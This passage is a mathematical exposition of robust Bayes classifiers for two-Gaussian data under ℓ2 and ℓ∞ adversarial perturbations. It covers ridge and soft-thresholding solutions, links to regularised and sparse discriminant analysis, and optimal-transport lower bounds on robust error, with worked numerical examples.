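With a spherical covariance, every vector is an eigenvector, so the best classifier at every budget below ‖μ‖₂ is sign(μ·x), the rule Dobriban and colleagues start from when the classes are equally common. Training against an ℓ2 adversary therefore cannot improve on the direction of μ. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, compared two classifiers learned from such data. One used linear discriminant analysis, which estimates the standard Bayes rule and ignores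 the adversary, and the other was fitted to withstand the attack. Under ℓ2 attack, linear discriminant analysis had the higher robust accuracy, mostly by a very small amount.

When the covariance is diagonal, the exception depends on the attack norm. Under an ℓ2 attack, the standard Bayes classifier stays optimal if all features with a nonzero mean have the same variance, whatever the sizes of their means. The condition that Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues derived for ℓ∞ is that the nonzero means have the same absolute value, whatever the variances. For example, with Σ = I and μ = (2, 0.5), the standard weights are optimal against an ℓ2 attack but not against an ℓ∞ attack. With Σ = diag(1, 0.04) and μ = (1, 1), they are optimal only against the ℓ∞ attack.

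### The same classifier from random noise

Suppose that there is no adversary, and that each data point instead receives independent Gaussian noise with distribution N(0, τI). Independent Gaussian vectors add to a Gaussian vector whose covariance is the sum of theirs, so the noisy data have the distribution

x | y ~ N(yμ, Σ + τI).

If Gaussian noise of variance τ in every direction replaces the adversary, the covariance of the data becomes Σ + τI. The standard Bayes classifier then has weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, which equal w*, so the best defence against an ℓ2 adversary is the Bayes classifier for the noisy data. The noise also explains the penalty (τ/2)‖w‖₂² in the ridge form of the problem, which is half of the variance τ‖w‖₂² that the noise adds to the score w·x.

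The same classifier, w*, is optimal for the noisy data and under attack, but its error differs. In the running example with τ = 0.2, the error is 1.8% on the noisy data and 4.3% under attack. The attack causes more errors because the adversary always pushes a point towards the boundary, while noise pushes it away about as often as towards it.

The equivalence suggests a simple defence, adding noise to the training data and fitting an ordinary classifier. On Gaussian data with unlimited samples, this gives the robust Bayes classifier if the noise has the right variance. That variance comes from the equation for τ, which requires μ and Σ to solve, and is not the ε² or ε²/d one might guess from the length of the perturbation.

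### Ridge terms that correct for small samples

Statisticians were adding a multiple of the identity to covariance matrices long before anyone studied adversarial examples. In regularised discriminant analysis, which Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, trace to work of the 1980s, the weights are

(Σ̂ + ρI)⁻¹δ̂,

where Σ̂ is the covariance estimated from the sample, δ̂ is half the difference between the two estimated class means, and ρ > 0 is a tuning parameter (λ in their notation). Apart from the estimates, this is the formula for w*.

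The constant has a different purpose, though, which is to correct for errors in the sample covariance. The sample covariance is unreliable unless there are many more samples than features. Its smallest eigenvalues tend to be too small, so inverting the matrix produces weights that are too large. With more features than samples, it has no inverse. Adding ρ makes the matrix invertible and shrinks the weights, and the statistician can choose the value that gives the lowest error on unperturbed points. The constant becomes less necessary as the sample grows. With a fixed number of features, Σ̂ approaches Σ, and discriminant analysis approaches the standard Bayes rule without any ridge term. Dobriban and Wager also study ridge regression, and find that the best constant there is the number of features per sample divided by the signal strength, which also goes to zero as the sample grows.

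The ridge parameter τ does not go to zero as the sample grows, because it is part of the solution even when μ and Σ are known exactly. In that case, the attack budget determines τ, so it needs no tuning. Someone who learns a classifier from few samples and also expects an attack has two reasons to add a constant to the covariance.

If the estimates of μ and Σ are accurate, a classifier with any ridge term ρ > 0 is the robust Bayes classifier for the budget ε = ρ‖(Σ + ρI)⁻¹μ‖₂. A ridge term chosen for statistical reasons therefore also protects against ℓ2 attacks.

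### Fitting the Gaussians under attack instead

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arrive at a similar-looking change to the covariance from a different objective. Their paper argues that adversarial examples exist because classifiers rely on features that predict well but are easy to perturb, and it uses the two-Gaussian model to illustrate the argument. They fit a mean and a covariance by maximum likelihood while an ℓ2 adversary perturbs the data. The fitted parameters minimise

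E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ; yμ, Σ) ],

where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density. They then classify with the standard Bayes rule for the fitted parameters.

The fitted mean turns out to be the true one. For budgets below a threshold that depends on the true covariance Σ, the fitted covariance is

Σ_r = ½Σ + sI + √(sΣ + ¼Σ²),

where s stands for the reciprocal of the Lagrange multiplier in the paper, and grows with ε. The result applies to a slightly relaxed problem in which the perturbations need to have a mean squared length of ε² instead of each staying within the budget. The relaxation becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows.

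Despite its square root, the formula for Σ_r is similar to Σ + τI. In a direction with variance λᵢ, the fit adds an amount that rises from s, when λᵢ is close to zero, towards 2s when λᵢ is large. Because this amount is close to constant, directions with little variance again lose the most weight relative to the others.

Both changes therefore make the covariance rounder, which limits how far the weights can point away from μ. Ilyas and colleagues use the fact that the smallest possible cosine of the angle between μ and Σ⁻¹μ is 2√k/(1 + k), where k is the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by the smallest. In the running example, k is 25, which allows an angle of up to 67°, and the actual angle is within a degree of that limit. Adding τ = 0.2 lowers k to 5, the limit to 42°, and the actual angle to 37°.

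The two results differ because the adversary tries to raise a different loss in each. In the likelihood problem, the adversary makes a point improbable under its own class by pushing it away from its class mean. This moves about half the points away from the other class, which makes them easier to classify. The position of the other class does not affect this attack, so s depends on Σ and ε but not on μ. The ridge parameter τ depends on Σ, ε and μ, because an adversary who wants a wrong answer must push the point across a boundary whose distance depends on μ.

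Doubling both means in the running example shows the difference. At ε = 0.534, τ drops from 0.2 to about 0.04 because the same perturbation now matters less, but Σ_r doesn't change. With the original means, the fitted variances are 1.57 and 0.45, and the classifier fitted with Σ_r has a robust error of 4.4%, almost as low as the optimal 4.3%. With the doubled means, it makes about 20 errors per million points under attack, eight times as many as the robust Bayes classifier. The figures for Σ_r use a mean squared length of ε², though some lines of the paper's appendix use ε instead.

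## The ℓ∞ attack: removing weak features

An ℓ∞ adversary can move every feature by the full ε, whereas an ℓ2 adversary who moves one feature has less budget left for the others. When the features are independent, the robust Bayes classifier for the ℓ∞ attack ignores every feature whose class means lie within ε of zero and reduces the influence of the rest, instead of adding a ridge term.

### Independent features

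Suppose that Σ is diagonal, with variances σ₁², …, σ_d². The worst shift then minimises the sum

(μ₁ − z₁)²/σ₁² + … + (μ_d − z_d)²/σ_d²,

subject to |zᵢ| ≤ ε for each feature. Neither the sum nor the constraints link one coordinate to another, so we can minimise each term on its own. If |μᵢ| ≤ ε, the choice zᵢ = μᵢ makes the term zero. Otherwise the best the adversary can do is to move the mean towards zero by the full ε. Therefore

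z*ᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · min(|μᵢ|, ε).

The variance σᵢ² only scales its term, so it has no effect on z*ᵢ. Subtracting z* from μ reduces the absolute value of each coordinate by ε and sets it to zero if it was smaller than ε, an operation called soft-thresholding. Writing (t)₊ for the larger of t and 0, the weights of the robust Bayes classifier are

wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · (|μᵢ| − ε)₊ / σᵢ².

In words, one soft-thresholds the mean and then divides by the variance. The lowest robust error is

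Φ̄( √( (|μ₁| − ε)₊²/σ₁² + … + (|μ_d| − ε)₊²/σ_d² ) ).

Bhagoji and colleagues give the shift for Σ = I as min(μᵢ, ε), without the signs. This is correct if no mean is negative, which one can arrange by flipping the sign of some features. Dobriban and colleagues find that the soft-thresholded mean gives the best linear classifier. The shift argument shows that no nonlinear classifier does better, with equal or unequal classes. (Some defences based on likelihood ratios use the same thresholding, but apply it to the test point.)

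### Why a small variance does not save a feature

Whether the classifier uses a feature depends only on whether |μᵢ| exceeds ε. In the running example, μ = (2, 0.5) and Σ = diag(1, 0.04). If we reduce the standard deviation of the second feature from 0.2 to 0.001, this feature alone separates the classes almost perfectly without an attack, since its class means are 500 standard deviations from zero. At ε = 0.49, the adversary can reduce its mean to 0.01, which is still ten standard deviations from zero, and the lowest robust error is below 10⁻²³. At ε = 0.5, the adversary can cancel the mean. The second feature then has the same distribution in both classes, and the lowest robust error rises to 6.7%, the value for the first feature alone.

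The same threshold appears in the dual problem, which chooses the classifier's weights w to minimise ½wᵀΣw − μᵀw + ε‖w‖₁. Suppose feature i has zero weight, and we give it a small weight of size t with the same sign as μᵢ. This raises the mean score of the positive class by t|μᵢ|, but lets the adversary lower the score by a further tε. The variance of the score grows by only t²σᵢ², which is negligible for small t. So including the feature helps if and only if |μᵢ| > ε, however small σᵢ² is.

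By the same test, every independent feature with a nonzero mean gets some weight under ℓ2. If the classifier already uses other features, a small weight t on a new one increases ‖w‖₂ only in proportion to t², which is less than the benefit t|μᵢ| when t is small enough. In the modified example with a standard deviation of 0.001, the best weights against an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.5 are about (1.99, 100). The adversary uses nearly all of its budget on the second feature and barely changes the first, so the lowest robust error is 2.3%.

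The worst ℓ∞ shift leaves the fraction (1 − ε/|μᵢ|)₊ of a feature's mean, so features with smaller means lose a larger fraction. Under the ℓ2 attack, the remaining fraction is σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + τ), which depends on the feature's variance instead.

A feature with a small mean and a small variance, like the second one in the running example, does badly under both attacks. A feature with a large mean and a small variance loses much more under the ℓ2 attack than one with the same mean and a large variance, but both lose the same fraction under the ℓ∞ attack.

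### The running example under ℓ∞

With the second feature's original standard deviation of 0.2 and a budget of ε = 0.3, soft-thresholding turns the mean (2, 0.5) into (1.7, 0.2). Dividing by the variances gives the weights (1.7, 5). The effective mean has a Σ⁻¹-length of √(1.7² + 0.2²/0.04) = √3.89 ≈ 1.97, so the lowest robust error is Φ̄(1.97), or 2.4%. For the standard Bayes classifier, with weights (2, 12.5), the adversary lowers the typical score from 10.25 to 10.25 − 0.3 × 14.5 = 5.9. Dividing by the score's standard deviation, √10.25, gives 1.84, so the robust error is Φ̄(1.84), or 3.3%.

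The table shows the same calculation for other budgets. For comparison, it gives the ratio of the two weights in the best classifier against an ℓ2 attack with the same ε.

| Budget ε | Best weights, ℓ∞ | Second weight ÷ first, ℓ∞ | Second weight ÷ first, ℓ2 | Lowest robust error, ℓ∞ | Robust error of standard Bayes classifier, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 12.5) | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
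| 0.1 | (1.9, 10) | 5.26 | 5.07 | 0.29% | 0.30% |
| 0.3 | (1.7, 5) | 2.94 | 2.85 | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | (1.6, 2.5) | 1.56 | 1.97 | 4.7% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0) | 0 | 1.39 | 6.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.54 | 15.9% | 90.8% |

Up to ε = 0.3, the optimal classifiers for the two attacks weight the features in almost the same ratio. Beyond that, the ratio drops quickly to zero for the ℓ∞ attack, while it declines slowly towards 0.25 for the ℓ2 attack.

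The robust classifier for ε = 0.3 has an error of 0.14% on unperturbed points, twice the 0.07% of the standard Bayes classifier. At ε = 0.5 the error rises to 2.3%, because the classifier no longer uses its better predictor.

### Many weak features

An ℓ∞ perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, so a tiny change to each feature can add up to a large change when there are many features. In the example of Dan and colleagues, such a perturbation cancels a mean with equal entries. Adding more independent features with the same mean would not help, because the attacker can cancel those too with the same ε. It would help against an ℓ2 attack with a fixed budget, because the length of the mean grows with √d.

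In a more realistic case, one strong feature has mean 2 and 10,000 weak features have mean 0.05 each, all independent with variance 1. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but together they contribute 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 to the squared length of μ, compared with 4 from the strong feature. The standard Bayes classifier uses all the features and misclassifies about four points in 100 million.

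An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.05, a twentieth of a standard deviation in each feature, cancels all 10,000 weak means. The robust Bayes classifier uses only the strong feature and has a robust error of Φ̄(1.95), or 2.6%. The standard Bayes classifier still puts weight on the weak features, which the adversary can shift all at once, and its robust error is 23.4%. An ℓ2 attack with the same ε would raise the standard classifier's error only to about five in 100 million.

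Dobriban and colleagues compare soft-thresholding with an earlier model in which one feature matches the label with a fixed probability and the others are each weakly correlated with it. They note that soft-thresholding also does not use the non-robust features.

Dan and colleagues used a similar mean in a simulation with 50 features, Σ = I and ε = 0.1. The first feature has mean r + 0.1 and the other 49 have mean 0.1, exactly what the adversary can cancel. The best classifier uses only the first feature and has a robust error of Φ̄(r). When μ is known exactly, the formula for linear classifiers gives the standard rule, sign(μ·x), a robust error of 37.2% for r = 0.5, compared with an optimum of 30.9%. Its error is 19.9% against an optimum of 15.9% for r = 1, and 2.9% against 2.3% for r = 2.

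Bhagoji and colleagues plot how the best achievable performance declines as the ℓ∞ budget ε grows, using Σ = I with d = 10 and d = 1,000. The vertical axis shows α*, which is half the AdvSNR and, for Σ = I, equals the ℓ2 norm of the soft-thresholded mean. The curves flatten as ε grows because the adversary completely cancels more features, and increasing ε further has no effect on those features.

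The slope of such a curve shows why the dimension matters. Differentiating the length of the soft-thresholded mean with respect to ε gives

slope of α* = −‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂.

For a vector with k nonzero entries, the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ lies between 1 and √k, and it equals √k when those entries all have the same absolute value. At small budgets, α* can therefore fall by up to 3.2 times the increase in ε with 10 features, and by up to 31.6 times the increase with 1,000. Once a single feature is left, α* falls by exactly the increase in ε. If many features have absolute means spread evenly between 0 and some maximum M, α* is approximately ‖μ‖₂(1 − ε/M)^(3/2). A budget of M/2, half of what would remove every feature, then reduces α* by about 65%.

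Bhagoji and colleagues interpret the cancelled features as "non-robust features that are nevertheless useful for classification". Every feature with a nonzero mean helps when there is no adversary, and the attack budget determines which of them remain useful. On this reading, a feature is non-robust only relative to a particular attack. A weak feature that is worthless under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 keeps nearly all of its value under an ℓ2 budget of 0.05. For independent features, this interpretation fits the formula exactly, because comparing |μᵢ| with ε determines separately whether each feature remains useful, but it is harder to apply when features are correlated.

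### Correlated features

If Σ has nonzero entries off the diagonal, the quadratic programme no longer splits into separate terms. The worst shift still minimises (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) subject to −ε ≤ zᵢ ≤ ε for every i, and the weights still solve the dual problem with the penalty ε‖w‖₁. There is no formula for each coordinate, but there is a simple test for whether a proposed solution is correct. For every attack norm, the solution satisfies w·z* = ε‖w‖*, which under ℓ∞ reads

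w₁z*₁ + … + w_dz*_d = ε|w₁| + … + ε|w_d|.

No term on the left can exceed the corresponding term on the right, because |z*ᵢ| ≤ ε. The sums can be equal only if every pair of terms is equal. This gives the optimality conditions

- z*ᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ) if wᵢ ≠ 0,
- |z*ᵢ| ≤ ε if wᵢ = 0,

together with z* = μ − Σw. Bhagoji and colleagues derive the corresponding equalities for a general norm from complementary slackness, a standard property of convex programmes. Because the problem is convex, any w that meets the conditions is the solution.

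The conditions also determine when a correlated feature drops out. The adversary moves every feature that the classifier uses by the full ε, but may move an unused feature by less. Feature i is unused when a shift of at most ε can bring its mean to (Σw)ᵢ, the value that a linear regression on the used features would predict from their shifted means. The feature then adds no information to the ones in use. If it is uncorrelated with all of them, the predicted value is zero, as in the diagonal case.

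Instead of a general-purpose solver, one can use coordinate descent, which works on the weights directly and needs only soft-thresholding. Start with w = 0 and update one weight at a time, holding the others fixed. For feature i, compute

rᵢ = μᵢ − (the sum of Σᵢⱼwⱼ over all other features j),

soft-threshold rᵢ by ε, and divide the result by the variance Σᵢᵢ. This is the exact minimiser of the dual objective in wᵢ. Repeating the updates in turn converges to the optimal weights, and when Σ is diagonal a single pass is enough.

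### Why one cannot simply threshold the mean first

When features are correlated, soft-thresholding μ as if Σ were diagonal and then multiplying by Σ⁻¹ can give a worse classifier than ignoring the adversary. For example, suppose two features have means μ = (1, 0.3), unit variances and a correlation of 0.6, and that ε = 0.2.

Coordinate descent solves this problem in one pass. The first update soft-thresholds 1 to 0.8. For the second feature, r₂ = 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.18, which is smaller than 0.2 in absolute value, so the weight is zero. Nothing changes when we return to the first feature, so the solution is w = (0.8, 0). It meets the optimality conditions, with z* = μ − Σw = (1, 0.3) − (0.8, 0.48) = (0.2, −0.18). The effective mean has a Σ⁻¹-length of 0.8, so the lowest robust error is Φ̄(0.8), or 21.2%.

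The shortcut starts from the soft-thresholded mean (0.8, 0.1), and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives weights of about (1.16, −0.59). The three classifiers compare as follows:

| Classifier | Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes | (1.28, −0.47) | 14.3% | 23.0% |
| Soft-threshold μ, then apply Σ⁻¹ | (1.16, −0.59) | 14.7% | 25.0% |
| Robust Bayes | (0.8, 0) | 15.9% | 21.2% |

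The shortcut fails because it moves the second feature in the wrong direction. In the standard Bayes classifier, the second feature has a positive mean but a negative weight. It mainly serves to cancel noise it shares with the first feature. Given a correlation of 0.6 and a mean of 1 in the first feature, we would expect a mean of 0.6 in the second, but the actual mean is only 0.3. This shortfall of 0.3 is the information the second feature adds.

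The adversary can remove this information by lowering the first mean to 0.8 and raising the second from 0.3 to 0.48, which is exactly 0.6 × 0.8. Soft-thresholding instead lowers the second mean to 0.1, which widens the shortfall to 0.38. The resulting classifier relies more on the second feature than the standard one does, even though it should ignore that feature.

So a feature can drop out even though its mean is larger than ε. A feature with the same mean in both classes can still help by canceling noise. If we change the means to (1, 0) and leave the rest as it is, the best weights are about (1.06, −0.44), and using the second feature lowers the robust error from 21.2% to 19.1%.

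With three features, one that gets no weight at a small budget can get all the weight at a larger one. Let all variances be 1, let the first two features be uncorrelated, and let the third have a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. With μ = (0.94, 0.94, 1.1) and ε = 0.1, the best weights are (0.84, 0.84, 0), which ignore the feature with the largest mean. At ε = 0.8 they are (0, 0, 0.3), which ignore the other two. Independent features drop out one by one in order of |μᵢ| as the budget grows and never return, but when features are correlated there may be no fixed ranking from robust to non-robust, because the value of a feature depends on which others the classifier uses.

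### The link with sparse discriminant analysis

Statisticians had arrived at almost the same optimisation problem for a different reason. Their aim was to avoid inverting the sample covariance Σ̂. Cai and Liu (2011), in *A Direct Estimation Approach to Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis*, estimate the weights directly by solving

minimise ‖β‖₁ subject to |(Σ̂β − δ̂)ᵢ| ≤ λ for every i,

where δ̂ is the difference between the two sample means. The difference is twice the μ used here, so if μ and Σ are known, their constraint with λ = 2ε is the condition |(Σw − μ)ᵢ| ≤ ε for w = β/2. The robust Bayes classifier satisfies the same constraint. Among all the weights that do, it has the smallest score variance wᵀΣw, whereas Cai and Liu choose those with the smallest ℓ1 norm. For diagonal Σ both choices give the soft-thresholded mean divided by the variances.

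Cai and Liu also note that the best weights are (1, 0, …, 0) whenever the difference between the means equals the first column of Σ. This explains the two-feature example above, where the worst shift turns μ into (0.8, 0.48), a multiple of the first column.

A second method is closer to the dual. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) describes how Mai and colleagues recast discriminant analysis as a penalised regression of the labels, coded as −1 and 1, on the features. With an ℓ1 penalty and a known distribution, this means minimising

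½E[(y − w·x)²] + λ‖w‖₁.

Setting the derivative to zero and comparing the result with the optimality conditions shows that any nonzero solution w points in the same direction as the robust Bayes weights for the budget ε = λ/(1 − μ·w). Standard software for ℓ1-penalised regression can therefore compute the robust classifiers for all budgets.

As with the ridge term under ℓ2, the statistical penalty shrinks as data accumulate, but the attack budget ε stays the same. Cai and Liu assume that most of the true weights are zero or nearly so, and use λ to guard against sampling error. In their theory, λ shrinks in proportion to √(log d / n) for n samples if the other quantities stay fixed. The budget ε sets weights to zero even when every entry of Σ⁻¹μ is large.

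## The optimal-transport bound on every classifier's error

The lower bound behind the quadratic programme came from an adversary who shifts each class as a whole. That bound holds for any two distributions, but when the classes are not Gaussian, a constant shift may be far from the most damaging attack. Bhagoji and colleagues used optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, to find a bound that is exact for every pair of distributions. The two classes are equally likely below unless stated otherwise.

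### Two points that no classifier can both get right

If the adversary can move a positive point x and a negative point x′ to the same location, every classifier makes a robust error on at least one of them, because it assigns that location a single label. With a norm budget ε, the adversary can do this exactly when ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2ε, since the midpoint is then within ε of both points. If the points are further apart, the triangle inequality rules out a shared location.

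To get from two points to an error rate, we pair up all the points in the two classes using a coupling. A coupling is a joint distribution of a positive point X₊ and a negative point X₋ in which each point keeps the distribution of its own class, so couplings differ only in how they pair the points. For example, we can draw the two points independently or, in the Gaussian model, draw X₊ and set X₋ = X₊ − 2μ.

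Let e₊ and e₋ be the robust error rates of some classifier on the two classes. Every pair within 2ε contains at least one robust error, so under any coupling

e₊ + e₋ ≥ P( ‖X₊ − X₋‖ ≤ 2ε ).

The robust error is half of the left side, so the coupling with the most pairs within 2ε gives the highest bound. In optimal-transport terms, a pair costs 1 if its points are more than 2ε apart and 0 otherwise, and the transport cost C between the classes is the lowest average cost of any coupling. The inequality becomes robust error ≥ ½(1 − C).

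The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues is that this bound is always attained:

lowest robust error = ½(1 − C).

They prove the theorem for more general attacks, in which each point has its own set of allowed perturbed versions and a pair costs 1 if the two sets share no point. The sets must be nonempty and closed and must vary continuously in a certain sense, as norm balls do. Without an adversary, a pair costs 0 only if its two points are the same. C is then the total variation distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap, and the theorem reduces to the textbook formula for the standard Bayes error.

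### From classifiers to potentials and back

The hard part of the theorem is to show that some classifier reaches the bound. This is where Kantorovich duality comes in, a general result about transport costs. Suppose two functions f and g satisfy

g(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′) for every x and x′,

where c is the cost of a pair. Such functions are called potentials. Averaging the inequality over any coupling shows that E[g(X₋)] − E[f(X₊)] cannot exceed the average cost, so every pair of potentials gives a lower bound on C. By Kantorovich duality, the best of these lower bounds equals C.

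Any classifier defines a pair of potentials, g and f. Let g(x′) be 1 if the classifier labels the negative point x′ correctly under every allowed perturbation, and 0 otherwise. Let f(x) be 0 if it labels the positive point x correctly under every allowed perturbation, and 1 otherwise. Then g(x′) − f(x) equals 1 only if the classifier labels both points correctly under every allowed perturbation. Two such points are more than 2ε apart, so their cost is also 1. The average of g minus the average of f is (1 − e₋) − e₊, which is 1 minus twice the robust error.

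Conversely, potentials f and g that take only the values 0 and 1 define a classifier. It answers +1 at every location within ε of a point where f = 0, and −1 everywhere else. Positive points with f = 0 are then safe. Negative points with g = 1 are also safe, because they are more than 2ε from every point where f = 0, so the adversary cannot push them into the +1 region. The robust error is therefore at most ½(1 − E[g(X₋)] + E[f(X₊)]), which equals ½(1 − C) if the potentials are optimal.

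The last step is to show that the best potentials can be chosen with values 0 and 1. Bhagoji and colleagues start from a minimum-cost coupling, so no exchange of partners can lower the total cost. From the pairs that cost 1, they follow chains that alternate between partners in the coupling and other points within 2ε. If a chain connected two of these pairs in the wrong way, exchanging partners along it would lower the total cost by 1, contradicting the choice of coupling. The points that the chains reach can therefore be separated consistently, and this separation defines the potentials.

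### Three points per class

A small example makes the theorem concrete. Let the negative class be equally likely to lie at −5, 0 or 3 on a line, and the positive class at 2, 4 or 9, with ε = 1. A pair costs 0 if its points are at most 2 apart:

| | Positive at 2 | Positive at 4 | Positive at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative at −5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative at 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

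With equal weights, at least one minimum-cost coupling is a one-to-one pairing, so the task is to find as many disjoint pairs of cost 0 as possible. Pairing 0 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives two such pairs, whereas pairing 2 with 3 would leave 0 and 4 without partners at cost 0. The remaining points, −5 and 9, form a pair of cost 1. The average cost is 1/3, and no pairing does better because −5 has no partner at cost 0. The lowest robust error is therefore ½(1 − 1/3) = 1/3, or two of the six points.

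The classifier that outputs +1 above 2 and −1 elsewhere has this error, since it is wrong about the points at 2 and 3 and robustly right about the other four. Its potential f is 1 at 2 and 0 at the other positive points, and its potential g is 0 at 3 and 1 at the other negative points. The average of g minus the average of f is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which matches the cost of the pairing. Bhagoji and colleagues note that for finite sets of points, the theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem of graph theory, by which the largest number of disjoint conflicting pairs equals the smallest number of points that must be removed to eliminate every conflict.

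All six points are distinct, so a classifier can have a standard error of zero. But such a classifier must change its prediction between 2 and 3 and again between 3 and 4. The adversary can move each of these three points onto a neighbour of the other class, so the classifier's robust error is at least 1/2.

The constant shift gives a weaker bound here. Shifting the classes towards each other makes two points coincide only if the gap between them equals the total shift. The three free pairs have gaps of 2, −1 and 1 (positive minus negative), so a single shift lines up at most one pair. The resulting bound is 1/6, half the true value.

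### Translate and pair in place

For the Gaussian model, one can guess both a coupling and a classifier and check that they match. A general way to construct the coupling is to choose an attack for each class and pair the original points that the attacks move to the same place. Each such pair has transport cost 0 because the adversary can make its two points coincide.

Bhagoji and colleagues use the simplest possible attack, the worst shift z*. Let p₊ and p₋ be the densities of the shifted classes, whose means are ±(μ − z*). The pairing then works as follows:

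- Draw a positive point x and move it to u = x − z*.
- With probability p₋(u)/p₊(u), or always if this ratio is above 1, pair it with the negative point that the attack moves to the same u, which is x − 2z*.
- Otherwise, pair it with a negative point drawn from those that this step leaves over.

Points paired in place differ by 2z*, whose norm is at most 2ε, so these pairs add nothing to C. The fraction of probability mass paired this way is the area under the pointwise minimum of the two densities. This area is twice the standard Bayes error of the shifted classes, which equals 2Φ̄(r) with r = ‖μ − z*‖_Σ⁻¹. Therefore C ≤ 1 − 2Φ̄(r).

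The opposite inequality comes from linear classifiers. The classifier with weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z*) has a robust error of Φ̄(r), so its potentials show that C ≥ 1 − 2Φ̄(r). The two bounds agree, which proves that the coupling and the classifier are both optimal. (The appendix of Bhagoji and colleagues gives the upper bound with its sign reversed; the main text has it right.)

In the running example, with μ = (2, 0.5), Σ = diag(1, 0.04) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the worst shift is (0.5, 0.5) and r = 1.5. The coupling pairs 2Φ̄(1.5) = 13.4% of the points in place. The shift moves the positive point (1, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.1), where the ratio of the densities is e^(−1.5), so the coupling pairs the point with (0, −0.4) in 22% of cases. The two points differ by 1 in each feature, which is twice the budget. Positive points whose first feature is 0.5 or less are always paired in place.

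For Gaussian classes, this proof gives the same bound as the elementary shift argument. For all other distributions, it guarantees that whenever a classifier's error exceeds the lower bound from a coupling, a better classifier or a better coupling exists.

### Couplings that are not shifts

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a shorter proof of the formula for classifiers whose +1 region is a closed set. They use Strassen's theorem, which for this cost takes the form

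C = the largest value of P₊(A) − P₋(A enlarged by 2ε) over closed sets A,

where P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of the two classes. A classifier that answers +1 within ε of A is robustly right about every positive point in A, and the only negative points it can get wrong are those within 2ε of A. The best set A therefore leads directly to a classifier with robust error ½(1 − C).

Pydi and Jog also use matching bounds to find optimal decision regions. They propose a coupling, compute its cost, guess the decision region and check that the region's robust error matches the bound given by that cost. In their examples, the region is easy to guess but the coupling is hard to find. They find optimal couplings for one-dimensional classes with normal, uniform and triangular distributions, and conclude that the optimal decision boundary can be sensitive to the attack budget.

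Suppose the positive class is N(0, 4) and the negative class is N(0, 1), so they have the same mean but different variances. The standard Bayes classifier predicts −1 between −1.36 and 1.36 and has an error of 33.9%. Shifting the classes by a constant in opposite directions only makes them easier to tell apart, so the shift argument cannot give a bound above 33.9%.

With a budget of 0.5, the true minimum robust error is 45.5%. The condition p₊(a + ε) = p₋(a − ε), from Frank's work on one-dimensional problems, gives boundaries at ±2.35 when p₊ and p₋ are the densities of these two classes. A coupling confirms that no other region has a lower robust error. It pairs each negative point beyond ±1.85 with a positive point 1 further out. It also pairs all positive points within 2.85 of the centre with negative points within 1.85 of it, and no two paired points are more than 1 apart. The standard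 Bayes classifier has a robust error of 51.9%, slightly worse than giving the same answer everywhere.

Pydi and Jog derive a simpler bound that does not require finding the best coupling. The p-Wasserstein distance W_p between two distributions is the p-th root of the lowest average of ‖X₊ − X₋‖^p over all couplings. Markov's inequality then gives

lowest robust error ≥ ½(1 − (W_p/2ε)^p).

They warn that such bounds are often too loose to use, and this one is useless on the Gaussian model. The optimal transport from one class to the other translates every point by 2μ, so W_p = 2‖μ‖ for every p. The bound is therefore zero or negative at every budget up to ‖μ‖, the whole range in which the true error is below 1/2.

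A limiting version of the same distance, W_∞, is much more informative. It is the smallest D for which some coupling keeps every pair within distance D, apart from pairs of total probability zero. Pydi and Jog prove that C = 0, meaning no classifier can beat an error of 1/2, exactly when W_∞ ≤ 2ε. For the Gaussian model, W_∞ is again 2‖μ‖, which recovers the threshold ε = ‖μ‖.

### Bounds from tails and moments

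Often one knows little about the classes beyond how widely they spread. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derives bounds for this situation. Let D be the distance between a centre point of each class, and suppose that in each class the probability of lying further than t from the centre is at most α(t). Dohmatob shows that for ε ≥ D

lowest robust error ≥ ½ − α((ε − D)/2).

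The proof uses only the triangle inequality. If two points are far apart but their centres are close, at least one point must be far from its own centre, and α limits how often that happens under any coupling.

Dohmatob counts a pair as free when its points are within ε of each other, instead of 2ε. The resulting bounds are valid, but they are those for an adversary with half the budget. Repeating the proof with 2ε replaces (ε − D)/2 with ε − D/2. A second theorem of Dohmatob's, which uses moments instead of tails, gives a lower bound of ½(1 − 4v/(ε − D)²) if the mean squared distance from the centre is at most v in each class. The threshold 2ε improves this to ½(1 − v/(ε − D/2)²). For v = 1, D = 1 and ε = 5, the bound rises from 37.5% to 47.5%.

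These results describe large budgets, where the error approaches 1/2, and they don't replace the exact formula for Gaussian data. Dohmatob applies the tail bound to spherical Gaussians under ℓ∞ attack. (The exponent in the printed example is missing a minus sign; the theorem includes it.) With 1,000 features and unit variances, the theorem gives a positive bound only when ε exceeds the distance between the means by more than 8.1, but the true minimum error is already 1/2 when ε is half the distance between the means. The tail and moment bounds are useful because they hold for any distribution with the same spread, including ones for which nobody can find the best coupling.

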